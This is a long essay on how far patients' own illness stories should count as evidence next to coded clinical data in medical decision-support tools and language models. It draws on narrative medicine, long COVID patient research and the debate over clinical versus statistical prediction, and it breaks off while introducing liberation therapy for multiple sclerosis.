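# Patient Narratives and Clinical Data in Medical AI: What Lived Experience Counts For as Evidence

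## Patient stories, clinical data and decision-support tools

A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician or patient a risk estimate, an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a particular case. Some of these tools are fairly simple formulas in a family doctor's record system. Others are large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read and write ordinary language. Most decision-support tools use the patient information that clinics and hospitals have on file, such as diagnosis codes, blood tests, scans and doctors' notes.

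Patients also know things about their illness, and they usually tell them as a story. Scholars in the medical humanities, who study illness through literature, history and philosophy, argue that these stories contain knowledge that never reaches the medical record. Others reply that medicine improved in large part by learning to be careful with stories. The dispute is older than AI, but software makes it more pressing, because information a tool does not receive cannot change its output. The dispute is about the evidential status of a patient's account, meaning how far it should change what we believe, and on which questions.

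### Stories, scores and records

A patient narrative is a patient's spoken or written account of illness, told in their own words and order. Researchers often use the term more loosely. According to *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives*, a systematic review, the field has no clear definition of a narrative and no guidance on its length or content. This may be why studies of narratives sometimes reach conflicting results.

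Structured self-report differs from a story because someone other than the patient has chosen the question and the possible answers, such as a pain rating from 0 to 10 or a yes or no to shortness of breath this week. A patient-reported outcome is a patient's own report of symptoms or functioning, usually collected with a tested questionnaire, that no clinician has reinterpreted. *Talking Cancer—Cancer Talking*, a linguistic study of cancer patients' accounts, points out that a questionnaire lets researchers calculate a score and compare groups of patients. But the researcher Meadows, quoted in *Torn between two lovers*, an essay on being a psychologist in a university medical centre, objected that the illness narrative gets lost in the process. *Experiences and management of breathing and shortness of breath* (Norman, Rejnö and Björck, 2025) reports that people with heart failure find it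 hard to rate their breathlessness on a single scale because they cannot tell what to base the rating on. Much of the quantitative research on patients' accounts tested scores and yes/no answers, so its results may not apply to stories.

Lived experience is what a person knows from having an illness or from caring closely for someone who has it. It is broader than a narrative, since a person can know a great deal about living with diabetes and never tell anyone. *Emotion in public involvement*, a conceptual review, reserves the related term "experiential knowledge" for insight that people gain by reflecting in depth on their experiences, so having had the feelings is not enough. First-hand knowledge can also be wrong. *No Ethics Needed?*, an article on involving patients and the public in research, ties lived experience to fairness for patients but says that it also includes biases and stereotypes.

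Clinical data are what the health system records about a patient: notes, codes, test results, vital signs, images and prescriptions. They are not entirely objective, because a fair amount of them comes from what patients say. A potassium level comes from a machine, but a record of chest pain comes from a patient who mentioned it and a doctor who decided to write it down. Bai, Cui and Finkelstein (2026), in *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, write that most information on signs and symptoms is still in free-text notes, where decision-support software has trouble using it.

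### Building a decision-support tool

*Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis* (Hippisley-Cox and Coupland, 2025) presents a risk score for British general practice, designed to estimate the chance that an adult has an undiagnosed cancer.

They began with the inputs, which statisticians call predictors. Theirs included age, sex, deprivation, smoking, alcohol, family history, existing illnesses and symptoms, and a second version of the score added common blood tests. Then they needed a label, the answer that the model learns to reproduce. Their label was a cancer diagnosis within two years in the patient's GP, hospital, death or cancer-registry records. (A label is always a stand-in. A cancer that went unnoticed for the whole two years counts here as no cancer.)

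Training means searching for the weights that best connect inputs to label. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland used the records of 7.46 million adults in England, about 130,000 of whom received a cancer diagnosis. Their method was a form of logistic regression, which in its simplest version looks like this:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the predicted probability, each x is an input and each b is its weight. The odds are p / (1 − p). If x₁ is a yes/no item, changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called the odds ratio. This ratio is the same for every patient unless the modellers add a term that lets the effect vary, for example with age.

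Validation means testing the finished tool on patients it was not built from. The researchers tested the score on 2.64 million people from English practices they had held back, and on 2.74 million people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Among other things, they measured the c statistic, which is how often the score ranks a randomly chosen person with cancer above a randomly chosen person without it. Chance alone would give 0.5. For the version with blood tests, the c statistic in England was 0.876 for men and 0.844 for women, and it was only slightly lower elsewhere. But outside England the score predicted too many cancers. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland think the likely cause is that those records had no links to hospital and registry data, so some real cancers were missing from the label and the score looked less accurate than it was. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation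 of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that external validation, on data from outside the original project, is an important step that researchers often neglect.

The tool gives the clinician a probability of cancer as a percentage. UK guidance recommends urgent referral when that probability passes 3%. At that threshold, the version without blood tests flagged 82.6% of the men and 77.4% of the women who turned out to have cancer.

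A score like this uses a fixed set of items, and information outside those items cannot affect the result, but anyone can look up each item's weight. A large language model can take in a whole note or conversation and answer in sentences about almost any condition, but nobody can look up how much a particular word such as "stairs" counted.

Some tools fall in between. In *Artificial intelligence for early detection of lung cancer in GPs' clinical notes*, Schut, Luik and colleagues (2025) turned Dutch GPs' free text into numbers and fed those into a logistic regression. The text-only model scored 0.88 on the same measure for patients from the networks that supplied its training data, and 0.79 for patients from other networks. Adding the coded data made almost no difference. Language models can also extract symptoms from notes. In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*,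 McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, now an old model, on emergency department notes. It scored 91 on a 100-point measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while diagnosis codes scored 45. The output was still a list of symptoms, each marked present or absent.

In all these cases the clinician wrote the text. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes another example, AI Consult, a tool in Nairobi clinics in which a language model checks what the clinician has typed and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The patient's own phrasing reaches the model only if the clinician types it.

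### From the stairs to a 1

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells her doctor on a Friday that she hasn't been able to climb the stairs since Tuesday, and that it feels like breathing through cloth. The doctor types "short of breath on exertion, 3 days" and adds the code for dyspnoea, the medical word for shortness of breath. A risk score on the same computer receives a 1 for dyspnoea.

Her wording is fairly ordinary. Norman and colleagues interviewed 45 Swedish heart-failure patients, who talked about stairs and uphill slopes, and one compared an old attack to drowning. *Inspiring change*, a review of humanities and social science work on breathlessness, describes how patients may also present the change in their routine, rather than the breathlessness, as the main problem.

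The doctor's note leaves out the stairs, which gave a rough measure of how little effort it takes to stop the patient. It also leaves out the cloth and replaces Tuesday with "3 days", which preserves the length of time but not the suggestion that something happened on a particular day. In return, the doctor gets a line that any colleague can take in within two seconds and will understand in much the same way. The note may even contain something the patient didn't volunteer, if the doctor wrote "on exertion" after asking whether she was also breathless at rest.

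The code then drops the three days and the exertion. The exertion could have been kept, because British GP records had a code for "short of breath on exertion" and even one for "short of breath dressing/undressing". *Identifying clinical features in primary care electronic health record studies* (Watson, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) found both codes in the records of 28,216 people with lung cancer, but doctors had used the dressing code only once in 13,091 recorded episodes. Plain "shortness of breath" made up a quarter of those episodes. Coding does let a computer count her alongside patients from hundreds of other practices, however their doctors write.

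Often, though, the record has no code for a patient's symptom. Crabb, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of International Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems, Tenth Revision*, compared codes with notes for 2,201 people tested for covid-19 in Utah. Codes picked up only 24% of the patients whose notes recorded shortness of breath. When the code was present, the notes also recorded the symptom 93% of the time.

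The last step, from code to 1, follows a set procedure. Watson and colleagues set a variable to 0 for every code in the dictionary, changed it to 1 wherever the description matched a list of search terms, and then had GPs check the matches. A search for "sob" (shortness of breath), for example, also matches "transobturator tape". In the end, 49 codes fed a single variable. Breathlessness scores of "very slight" and "almost maximal" both become 1. This loses detail but creates the large groups needed to estimate a weight with any precision.

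A 0 is harder to interpret than a 1. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland counted a yes/no item as absent unless the GP record showed it, and they acknowledge that patients may not mention symptoms and doctors may not record them. Figures in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* show that, among 2,000 Dutch patients with chest infections, GPs' notes mentioned shortness of breath, whether present or absent, in only 51% of cases. In the other cases, a 0 would mean only that the notes didn't mention it.

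Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a tool estimates a 1% risk of heart failure for a woman of her age and history, and that its weight for dyspnoea corresponds to an odds ratio of 3. Recording her dyspnoea as 1 raises her odds from 0.0101 to 0.0303, so her risk becomes 2.9%. Another woman of the same age and history, who has been slightly breathless at the top of the third flight of stairs for ten years, also gets 2.9%, because her dyspnoea is recorded as 1 too.

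A patient's remark that it feels like "breathing through cloth" might help to tell the causes of breathlessness apart. Sajadi, Majidi and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Dyspnea Descriptors and Underlying Causes of the Symptom*, asked 312 breathless emergency patients at an Iranian hospital how their breathing felt. Of those with heart failure, 74% chose "My breathing is heavy", compared with 3% of those with asthma. But the patients mostly picked phrases from a questionnaire, which did not include "breathing through cloth", so this was structured self-report. The researchers also excluded patients whose breathlessness had a cause outside those they were studying.

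### Four questions that evidence can answer

People who argue about whether a patient's story is good evidence often don't say what it is supposed to be evidence of. Doctors need to know at least four things: what is wrong, what will happen, which treatment works, and what matters to this patient.

The founders of evidence-based medicine separated the first three questions. Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence based medicine*, wrote that a question about a diagnostic test calls for a study of people suspected of having the disease, a question about prognosis calls for a study that follows patients from an early point in their illness, and a question about treatment ideally calls for a randomised trial. They included the patient's predicament, rights and preferences in their definition of clinical expertise. Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *The Oxford 2011 Levels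 of Evidence*, also arranged evidence by question. Their table has seven rows, including "Does this intervention help?", but none for what the patient cares about. That seems reasonable for a table of study designs, since no study of other people can settle what a particular patient cares about, but a reader who assumes the table covers all evidence will miss the fourth question.

The account from the woman on the stairs gives her doctor a reason to investigate and some idea where to look. After that, an ultrasound scan of her heart will probably be stronger evidence of what is wrong than anything else she can add. A score that predicts what will happen to her, built on millions of records, draws on far more outcomes than she or her doctor has seen. Her reports are still relevant to her prognosis, since worsening self-reported breathlessness in heart failure is associated with higher mortality,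 as Norman and colleagues note. If she takes a tablet and feels better by the weekend, that is weak evidence that the tablet works, because she might have recovered anyway.

Her priorities matter too. Suppose her bedroom is upstairs, and so is the husband she looks after. She would put up with a lot of breathlessness if she could climb the stairs twice a day. The scan cannot show this and the risk score does not include it, so her word is almost the only evidence of what matters to her.

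There are four main positions on how much her account should count. Many scholars in the medical humanities hold that stories like hers contain knowledge that clinical data miss. Defenders of evidence hierarchies, which rank types of study by how well they guard against error, would put measured data above stories. Specialists in health measurement want to turn patients' accounts into tested scores so they can count in the same way as other data. A more recent group of critics warns that AI tools can lead clinicians to believe patients less.

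## The case that stories hold knowledge that data miss

Writers in the medical humanities usually begin by separating illness from disease. In *The Illness Narratives* (1988), Arthur Kleinman, an American psychiatrist and anthropologist, uses "illness" for the way a sick person and the people around them perceive, live with and respond to symptoms. His examples of illness problems include being unable to climb the stairs to one's bedroom and being angry that nobody can see one's pain. He uses "disease" for what a practitioner creates from such complaints by recasting them in terms of a medical theory.

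Kleinman calls the recasting an enormous success when a doctor reduces chest pain to a treatable pneumonia, but a failure when a doctor prescribes drugs for coronary artery disease and nobody deals with the patient's fear, the conflict at work or the family's money trouble. He is mainly concerned with chronic illness, where the patient has to go on living with whatever the treatment doesn't remove.

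Patients also have theories about their illnesses. In *Patients and Healers*, Kleinman uses the term "explanatory models" for the ideas that patients and doctors hold about an episode of sickness and its treatment. Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, list questions to find out a patient's model, such as what the patient calls the problem, what they think caused it and what they most fear about the treatment. They complain that clinicians often treat the answers like a haemoglobin result and use them to end a conversation. They would probably consider a "patient's beliefs" box on an electronic form inadequate.

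Greenhalgh and Hurwitz (1999), in *Why study narrative?*, explain how a story differs from a set of measurements. A story unfolds over time and needs a teller and a listener. Nobody can say in advance which parts of it are relevant, because the teller decides that, sometimes prompted by the listener's questions. The builders of a risk score, by contrast, decide what is relevant before the score is used on any patient.

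Rita Charon, a general internist at Columbia University, turned these ideas into a programme for training doctors. In *Narrative Medicine* (2001), she defines narrative competence as the ability to absorb, interpret and respond to stories. She contrasts "logicoscientific" knowledge, which generalises and comes from a detached observer whom another could replace, with narrative knowledge, which is one participant's understanding of a particular situation. In practice, narrative knowledge involves a kind of close reading. I.M. Matters' *Narrative medicine skills bring physicians closer to patients* (2019) quotes Charon on attending to the plot and form of a patient's story, and to events in the order the patient tells them.

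Charon and her colleague Peter Wyer later tried to join this approach to evidence-based medicine in a 2008 *Lancet* article. According to Health Imaging's *Evidence-based medicine must link with personal judgment*, their "narrative evidence based medicine" treats research findings, what patients disclose about their circumstances and values, and the clinician's own judgement as evidence. Charon and Wyer also wrote that a clinician's interpretations of a patient can be tested like any other hypotheses. This is useful because it lets a sceptic ask what would show Charon and Wyer to be wrong. The answer depends on which claim they are making, since these texts contain at least four, often within a page of each other, and evidence for one may not support the others.

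### Sequence and context help with diagnosis

Greenhalgh and Hurwitz write that a patient's narrative may supply useful clues for diagnosis. Their main example is a man they call Robert, who told Hurwitz how he had learned 30 years earlier that he was diabetic. His tongue had become very dry, he was drinking a great deal and his stomach was upset. He suspected diabetes because a diabetic friend had once described the same symptoms. His doctor called this rubbish. A second doctor diagnosed an upset stomach, and the first later decided he had a venereal disease. By the time he went to the hospital, the five-minute walk to the bus stop took him 35 minutes. A nurse there read his referral letter, put him in a wheelchair and took him straight to the diabetic clinic.

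Robert was right and his doctors were wrong, and he knew because of his lived experience of someone else's diabetes. But his case is weaker evidence that the *story* mattered. Thirst and drinking a lot of fluids are on any checklist for diabetes, so a list of his symptoms would have been enough if either doctor had acted on it. The walk to the bus stop is a better example, because it shows how ill he had become and few doctors would think to ask about it. His case is also a selected one, since patients who mistakenly told their doctors they had diabetes are unlikely to appear in an article like this.

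A fair test would give some clinicians a patient's account in the patient's own order and others the same facts as an unordered list, then compare their diagnoses. If the clinicians with the list did just as well, the claim about sequence would be false. Context could still matter, because somebody has to hear the fact about the bus stop before it can go on the list. Russo (2021), in *Ricoeur's hermeneutic arc and the "narrative turn" in the ethics of care*, describes nurses picking up, almost by accident, clues that a diagnostic checklist might not include. Charon's 2001 article plausibly predicts, but does not show, that doctors who can't follow a patient's story will order less focused and more expensive tests and may miss the right diagnosis.

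### Stories show what the illness means and what the patient wants

*Culture, Illness, and Care*, a 1978 paper that Kleinman wrote with two colleagues, includes the case of a 60-year-old woman in a Boston hospital who was recovering from fluid on the lungs. She kept urinating in her bed and making herself vomit. The staff found this bizarre and called in a psychiatrist, and her long medical record contained nothing to explain it. When someone asked her, she said that she was the wife and daughter of plumbers. The doctors had told her she had water in her lungs, and she was trying to get it out through the pipes she pictured connecting her chest to her mouth and urethra. Once the staff explained the anatomy with diagrams, she stopped.

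Her account was wrong about the human body, but it was right about why she was vomiting and was close to decisive evidence of the cause.

Kleinman and Benson describe a Mexican man with HIV in California who wasn't bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly. The staff assumed that his cultural beliefs about the illness were the cause. An anthropologist talked to him and found that he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely, but he was a badly paid bus driver who often worked late-night shifts and didn't have time for regular visits.

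This claim depends on whether patients' concerns often differ from what clinicians would infer from the record, and whether learning about those concerns changes patients' care. The bus driver's clinicians guessed wrong, but we can't tell from a few striking cases how often that happens. Kleinman and Benson acknowledge that no robust evaluation research supports the large claims people make for training clinicians in "cultural competency", and they offer no trial of their proposed alternative.

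The claim that stories hold knowledge that data miss may not depend on stories either. Kleinman and Benson advise the busiest clinicians to routinely ask patients what matters most to them. A patient could answer in one sentence, without telling a story. The openness of the question seems to be what matters, because it allows answers such as "I work nights."

### Ill people know things about their bodies that others can't

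Kleinman describes illness partly as the experience of monitoring one's own body, including its wheezes, cramps and painful joints. Rosen (2021), in *Mapping out epistemic justice in the clinical space*, makes the stronger claim that patients have "unique knowledge" that a clinician cannot possibly attain.

The claim that stories hold knowledge that data miss could mean two things. One is that only the patient knows what the illness feels like, which is true more or less by definition and so doesn't tell a doctor much about anything else. The other is that patients learn how their bodies behave. *The Long or the Post of It?* (Cheston, Cenedese and Woods, 2023) quotes the journalist Lucy Adams, who was ill for months after a viral infection in 2020. Adams emptied the dishwasher one layer at a time, because emptying it all at once might bring on a migraine.

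Researchers could check predictions like Adams's rule about the dishwasher against a symptom diary and an activity monitor. The claim that stories hold knowledge that data miss would be true if patients forecast their own bad days better than a clinician working from the record, and false if they did no better. Patients might do well with some illnesses and badly with others.

Knowing how one's body behaves is different from knowing why it behaves that way. *Culture, Illness, and Care* describes a former railway conductor recovering from a heart attack, who believed that angina and coronary thrombosis were separate diseases and that nobody could have both. He thought that having the milder one protected him from the other, so he ignored almost all of his treatment. He believed this even though he had lived with heart trouble for two years and a cardiologist had fully explained the disease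 to him.

### Patients can describe an illness that medicine has no category for

The most ambitious claim is that stories can reveal an illness before medicine has a concept for it. A health system can't count patients under a code that doesn't exist, so its data will miss them however many there are. Long COVID is the best-known recent example.

In February 2020, a joint report by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China put the typical recovery time at about two weeks for mild cases of covid-19 and three to six weeks for severe ones. In *How and why patients made Long Covid*, Callard and Perego (2021), who both had the illness, trace how patients then drew attention to longer illness. Patients began sharing their accounts on social media in March. On 5 May the *British Medical Journal* published Paul Garner's description of his seven weeks of illness. Garner is a professor of infectious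 diseases, and other patients took his account to their appointments as proof that their symptoms were real. On 11 May an all-patient team published a survey that listed more than 50 lasting symptoms. Perego first used the hashtag #LongCovid on 20 May.

That same month Maria Van Kerkhove, who led the WHO's technical work on covid-19, said there was very little evidence of people with persistent symptoms. On 19 June she acknowledged "lingering effects" in some mild cases. The first paper that Callard and Perego cite as confirming a high rate of long-term symptoms came out on 9 July, and it covered only patients who had been in hospital. The WHO's director-general met patient advocates on 21 August. The patients were ahead by about two months.

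The official data on long COVID seem to have lagged mostly because nobody was collecting data on the people who had it. They were at home, and many had never had a test. A health system that had phoned a random sample of infected people every month with a list of symptoms would probably have found long COVID without hearing any patients' stories. But it would have needed a reason to make the calls and some idea of which symptoms to list, and patients' accounts supplied both.

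Patients also wrote the list of symptoms used to survey people with long COVID. *Patient-Led Research Collaborative* (McCorkell, Assaf and colleagues, 2021) describes how a newspaper article brought thousands of people into one online support group, and members of that group went on to run the surveys. *Characterizing long COVID in an international cohort* (Davis, Assaf and colleagues, 2021) reports on the second, larger survey, a structured questionnaire of 257 questions that took the typical respondent 69 minutes. It covered 203 symptoms, which the team drew from published research, case reports and patients' posts in support groups and on social media. The researchers analysed answers from 3,762 people in 56 countries who had been ill for more than 28 days. More than half had neither stayed in a hospital nor visited an emergency department or urgent care clinic. About 89% said their symptoms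 got worse after physical or mental effort, the same pattern as in Adams's account of the dishwasher.

The survey has serious limits as evidence of how common the illness is or how long it lasts. Davis and colleagues recruited through support groups and social media, which people who had already recovered had less reason to use, so their estimate that nearly 92% would have symptoms beyond 35 weeks can't be applied to everyone who catches the virus. Only 27% of respondents had ever tested positive. Those who tested negative reported much the same symptoms, apart from loss of smell and taste. Davis and colleagues point out that this group was tested late, a median of 43 days after falling ill, compared with 6 days for those who tested positive. But the two groups would also look alike if some respondents had a different condition with similar symptoms, and the survey had no comparison group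 of people who had never been infected.

Clinical tests didn't settle the matter either. Of 397 respondents with memory or thinking problems who had a brain MRI, 87% had a normal scan. Readers who trust the patients can conclude from this that the scan misses something, while sceptics can conclude that the cause lies outside the brain's visible structure or isn't covid.

To say how many people were affected, patients used figures from an app-based study of symptoms. The study reported in May that about one in 20 covid patients had long-term symptoms, and in June that one in ten might still have symptoms after three weeks. Callard and Perego describe how patients turned these figures into the hashtags #Covid1in20 and #Covid1in10. Their stories could establish that long illness happened but not how often, and they seem to have understood this.

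The claim that medicine had no category for the illness is debatable. Cheston and colleagues compare Adams's account with an essay by the American writer Laura Hillenbrand about an illness that began after an infection in 1987, and the two are strikingly similar. Hillenbrand was diagnosed with chronic fatigue syndrome, now usually called ME/CFS, and they cite estimates that around half of people with long COVID meet the criteria for it. A narrower claim looks secure to critics and enthusiasts alike, that patients' accounts showed a new virus was leaving many people ill for months when official statements implied otherwise.

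Health services eventually created their own categories. *Accessing care for Long Covid from the perspectives of patients* gives the official British ones, "ongoing symptomatic COVID-19" for symptoms lasting 4 to 12 weeks and "post-COVID-19 syndrome" after that, but uses "long COVID" because patients prefer it.

One success also doesn't tell us how often patients who describe an unrecognised illness turn out to be right. To find out, someone would have to count the proposed illnesses that were never confirmed. The accounts that were heard were not a random selection either. Callard and Perego note that doctors, academics and members of parliament found it easier to reach official channels, while discrimination kept many patients from marginalised communities from being heard. Philosophers call this kind of unfair doubt about a person's account epistemic injustice.

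### Objections to relying on narrative

In *Long Covid*, Rushforth, Ladds and colleagues (2021) analysed interviews and focus groups with 114 people who had the condition, 45 of them health professionals. They describe how people used chronology, metaphor and suspense to give persuasive accounts of a strange new illness. Those devices helped true accounts to spread but would have helped false ones just as much, and several critics of narrative medicine start from some version of this worry.

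Johanna Shapiro, who has long taught humanities to medical students, examined the reliability of illness narratives in a 2011 article. People forget, adjust their stories to the listener, and borrow plots from their culture, such as the brave fight against cancer. Shapiro argues that clinicians should listen with humility, as empathic witnesses, and not judge whether a story is authentic. This is good advice when the question is what the illness means to the patient, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone for a scan has to judge whether the pain began before or after a fall.

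Published narratives have a further problem because other people have edited them. Kleinman explains that he transcribed about half the quotations in his book from tape, reconstructed the rest from notes he took during the interviews, and changed some details to protect patients' identities, borrowing from other patients with similar problems. This does little harm to a book about what illness means, but it would matter a great deal to anyone using the exact wording or order of events as diagnostic evidence.

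In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the British philosopher Galen Strawson denies that everyone experiences life as a story, or that everyone should. Some people, himself included, have little sense that their past and present form a single plot. This counts against Greenhalgh and Hurwitz's claim that we fall ill, get better or worse, and die "by narrative". It counts less against the claims about evidence, because someone who doesn't see life as a story can still say that the breathlessness started on Tuesday. But a clinician who expects a well-formed plot may mistakenly trust such a patient less.

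Angela Woods, a medical humanities scholar at Durham University, made a related argument in *The Limits of Narrative* (2011), where she warned her colleagues against treating narrative as the natural way to express illness and neglecting other forms of expression. A defender could reply that Charon already has a broad view of what a patient tells, since she includes gestures, physical findings and silences. But if a silence counts as narrative, it becomes hard to say what evidence could ever show that narrative is unimportant. Woods still sees value in stories. She co-wrote the paper on Adams and Hillenbrand, which argues for reading long COVID accounts closely *as* narratives and treats it as odd that Callard and Perego barely use the word.

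In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), the philosopher of medicine Miriam Solomon treats narrative medicine as one method among several, alongside evidence-based medicine and expert consensus conferences, each with its own limits. One obvious limit is that a coherent story can be false. The conductor's theory of his heart was coherent, and his family agreed with it. Charon and Wyer's best reply is their earlier point that interpretations are hypotheses to be tested. If so, a story will often start an inquiry that something else has to finish. The exception is the question of what the patient wants, as with the woman on the stairs.

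### What this tradition says about AI

Recent authors mostly apply the old distinction between disease and illness to AI. In the editorial *Beyond the Algorithm*, the Turkish medical ethicist Erbay (2026) argues that an algorithm can map disease with great precision but cannot capture illness. Erbay imagines a woman whose tumour the software has correctly judged operable. She wonders whether she will live to see her daughter's wedding, and this thought, Erbay writes, "is not in the data. It is in the story."

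That argument holds for a risk score with a fixed list of inputs, but it is less convincing for a large language model. The wedding is missing from the data only because nobody wrote it down. If the woman mentioned it in a recorded consultation or typed it to a chatbot, the model would have it. Erbay also concedes that patients in some studies rated chatbots' answers as more empathetic than their doctors', and blames doctors' working conditions. The remaining argument is that a frightened person is owed the attention of another human being. That may well be true, but it is a moral claim, which tests of a model's accuracy can neither support nor refute.

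*Integrating AI with Narrative-Based Medicine* (Perspectives in Primary Care, 2024) suggests that language software could give doctors more time to listen by summarising histories and picking out key symptoms, but warns that patients may feel reduced to data points. *Integrating digital and narrative medicine in modern healthcare*, a 2025 systematic review, includes research finding that electronic health records can disrupt a patient's narrative, but can also support continuity of care if designers integrate records and narrative well.

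Chen's *Artificial Intelligence in Patient Narrative Interventions* makes the most specific proposal. Some hospitals already help patients write their life stories for the medical record, and each story takes many hours. Chen, a student at Rice University, suggests that a person hold the conversation while an AI system listens and drafts the story. The patient and clinician would then check the draft together for accuracy, voice and bias before it enters the record. Chen worries that a model trained on other people's stories will write about patients as types, and the joint check is partly meant to catch this. It would also give back to the patient the choice of what to include and what to leave out, which Greenhalgh and Hurwitz thought belonged to the teller and which the software would otherwise have made in its first draft.

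## The case for ranking measured data above stories

People who rank measured data above stories can accept much of what Kleinman and Charon say about illness. They object to using a story to settle what caused an illness or whether a treatment works. On those questions, they argue, a patient's account is a good source of ideas to test but weak evidence that any of them is right.

Concern about treating stories as evidence began with doctors' stories. Greenhalgh, Snow and colleagues (2015) recall in *Six ‘biases’ against patients and carers in evidence-based medicine* that the movement grew up partly in reaction to doctors who treated one patient according to what had happened to the last one. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* quotes a passage in which Gordon Guyatt, who coined the movement's name, and colleagues reject "unsystematic clinical experience" as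 sufficient grounds for a decision. A doctor who avoids a drug because the last patient on it had a stroke is making much the same mistake as a patient who takes one because it seemed to cure a neighbour.

### How a true story can mislead

Suppose a man with a long-term illness tries a new treatment, feels much better a month later and says so online. Everything he says could be true even if the treatment did nothing.

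Many illnesses get better without treatment, and others come and go. Expecting to improve can also make people feel better, or at least rate themselves as better, even when the treatment is a dummy. Doctors call this the placebo response. Memory can also exaggerate the improvement, because someone who believes a treatment worked may remember the weeks before it as worse than they were.

Regression to the mean is harder to spot. People tend to seek treatment when they feel unusually bad, and an unusually bad spell tends to give way to a more ordinary one. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that patients with a certain illness rate their fatigue at 5 out of 10 on average, and that the correlation between one month's rating and the next is 0.5. If the ratings are equally spread out in both months, the rating to expect next month is roughly

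5 + 0.5 × (this month's rating − 5)

Patients who sign up for a treatment when their fatigue is at 8 can expect it to be about 6.5 a month later without any treatment, a drop they would probably notice.

The audience can also draw the wrong conclusion if it hears only from patients who improved. A patient who felt no change has little reason to post a video about it, and a patient who died can't. Someone who reads a hundred accounts of improvement doesn't know whether a hundred people had the treatment or ten thousand.

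A randomised trial deals with these errors by randomly assigning patients to the treatment or to a dummy or sham version, so natural recovery and regression to the mean should be about equal in the two groups. If the patients don't know which they got, their expectations should be about equal too. The researchers record symptoms as they go, which leaves less to memory, and they try to follow everyone, including the people who got worse. The improvement in the sham group is an estimate of how much patients improve for reasons other than the treatment. Subtracting it from the improvement in the treated group gives an estimate of the treatment's effect.

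The more of these protections a study has, the higher it ranks in an evidence hierarchy. The Oxford table by Howick and colleagues ranks evidence on whether a treatment helps, with systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top. Single randomised trials come next, followed by studies that compare treated and untreated patients without randomising them. Case series, which describe treated patients without a comparison group, rank lower still. However, an observational study that finds a dramatic effect can rank alongside a randomised trial.

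One patient's experience can also rank high. For questions about a treatment's common harms, the top level of the Oxford table includes an "n-of-1" trial with the patient the doctor is asking about. That patient takes the drug and a placebo in random order over several periods, without knowing which is which, and records their symptoms. The hierarchy therefore marks down stories for lacking protection against the errors above, not for coming from a single person.

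### Doctors against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl separated the kind of information people have from the way they combine it. A clinician thinks it over, and a formula applies a fixed rule. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in all but one the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. This counts against the expectation that a doctor, who often has both the story and the measurements, will predict better than a formula that has only the measurements.

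*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those made by formulas. The predictions concerned human health and behaviour, from psychiatric diagnoses to students' grades. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The rest showed little difference. The formulas' advantage held even against more experienced clinicians.

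The formulas could use only information already coded as numbers or categories. The clinicians usually had the same information, and in some studies they had more, such as an interview with the person. The extra information doesn't seem to have helped much, since clinicians did relatively worse against the formulas when interview data were available. Perhaps an interview supplies vivid details that feel more predictive than they are. An interview is the closest thing in these studies to a patient's story, so this finding counts against the idea that hearing the story will improve a doctor's forecasts.

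The studies mostly compared two ways of combining information, so they don't show that the stories were useless. Many of the formulas' inputs must have come from somebody talking to the person. Meehl also described a case where judgment should override the formula. A formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction, even though the formula has no input for broken legs.

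Suppose the woman on the stairs mentions that she got off a long flight on Monday. A risk score with no input for flights would not change, but her doctor would start to worry about a blood clot in the lung. Open-ended stories are good at bringing out this sort of fact. But Meehl, writing later with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, warned that clinicians see too many such exceptions and overrule the formula when they should follow it.

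In medical diagnosis, prediction rules and doctors' judgement seem more evenly matched. According to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), differences between them probably come from how readily each calls a result positive. Whichever flags more people will miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, so the better method depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

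### When anecdotes beat statistics

Stories can sway people far more than their value as evidence justifies. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on whether anecdotes or statistics are more persuasive. Anecdotes had more influence when the threat was severe, the issue was health, or the issue affected people personally. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health, or the issue affected somebody else. In *UTA study*, a university press release (Booth, 2020), Ritesh Saini, one of the researchers, said that people make "more fact-based decisions when choosing for others".

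A patient choosing a treatment for a serious disease meets all three conditions for being swayed by an anecdote. The patient's doctor doesn't, because the doctor is choosing for someone else, and this is one reason to involve a doctor in the decision. Freling and colleagues studied persuasion, though, and being persuaded by an anecdote isn't always a mistake. Their results do imply that how convincing a frightened person finds a story is a poor guide to how much it proves.

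### Liberation therapy for multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis damages the protective covering around nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord. It can affect vision, balance, walking and the bladder, and its cause is uncertain. In the relapsing-remitting form, attacks come and then ease, so a patient's improvement may often reflect natural recovery or regression to the mean.

Paolo Zamboni, an Italian vascular surgeon, began studying MS after his wife developed it. He came to think that narrowed neck veins kept blood from draining properly out of the brain, and that iron built up there and set off the damage. His "liberation therapy" widened the veins with a small balloon. In 2009 he reported that patients had improved a year after the procedure, but the study had no untreated comparison group, and all 65 patients knew they had been treated.

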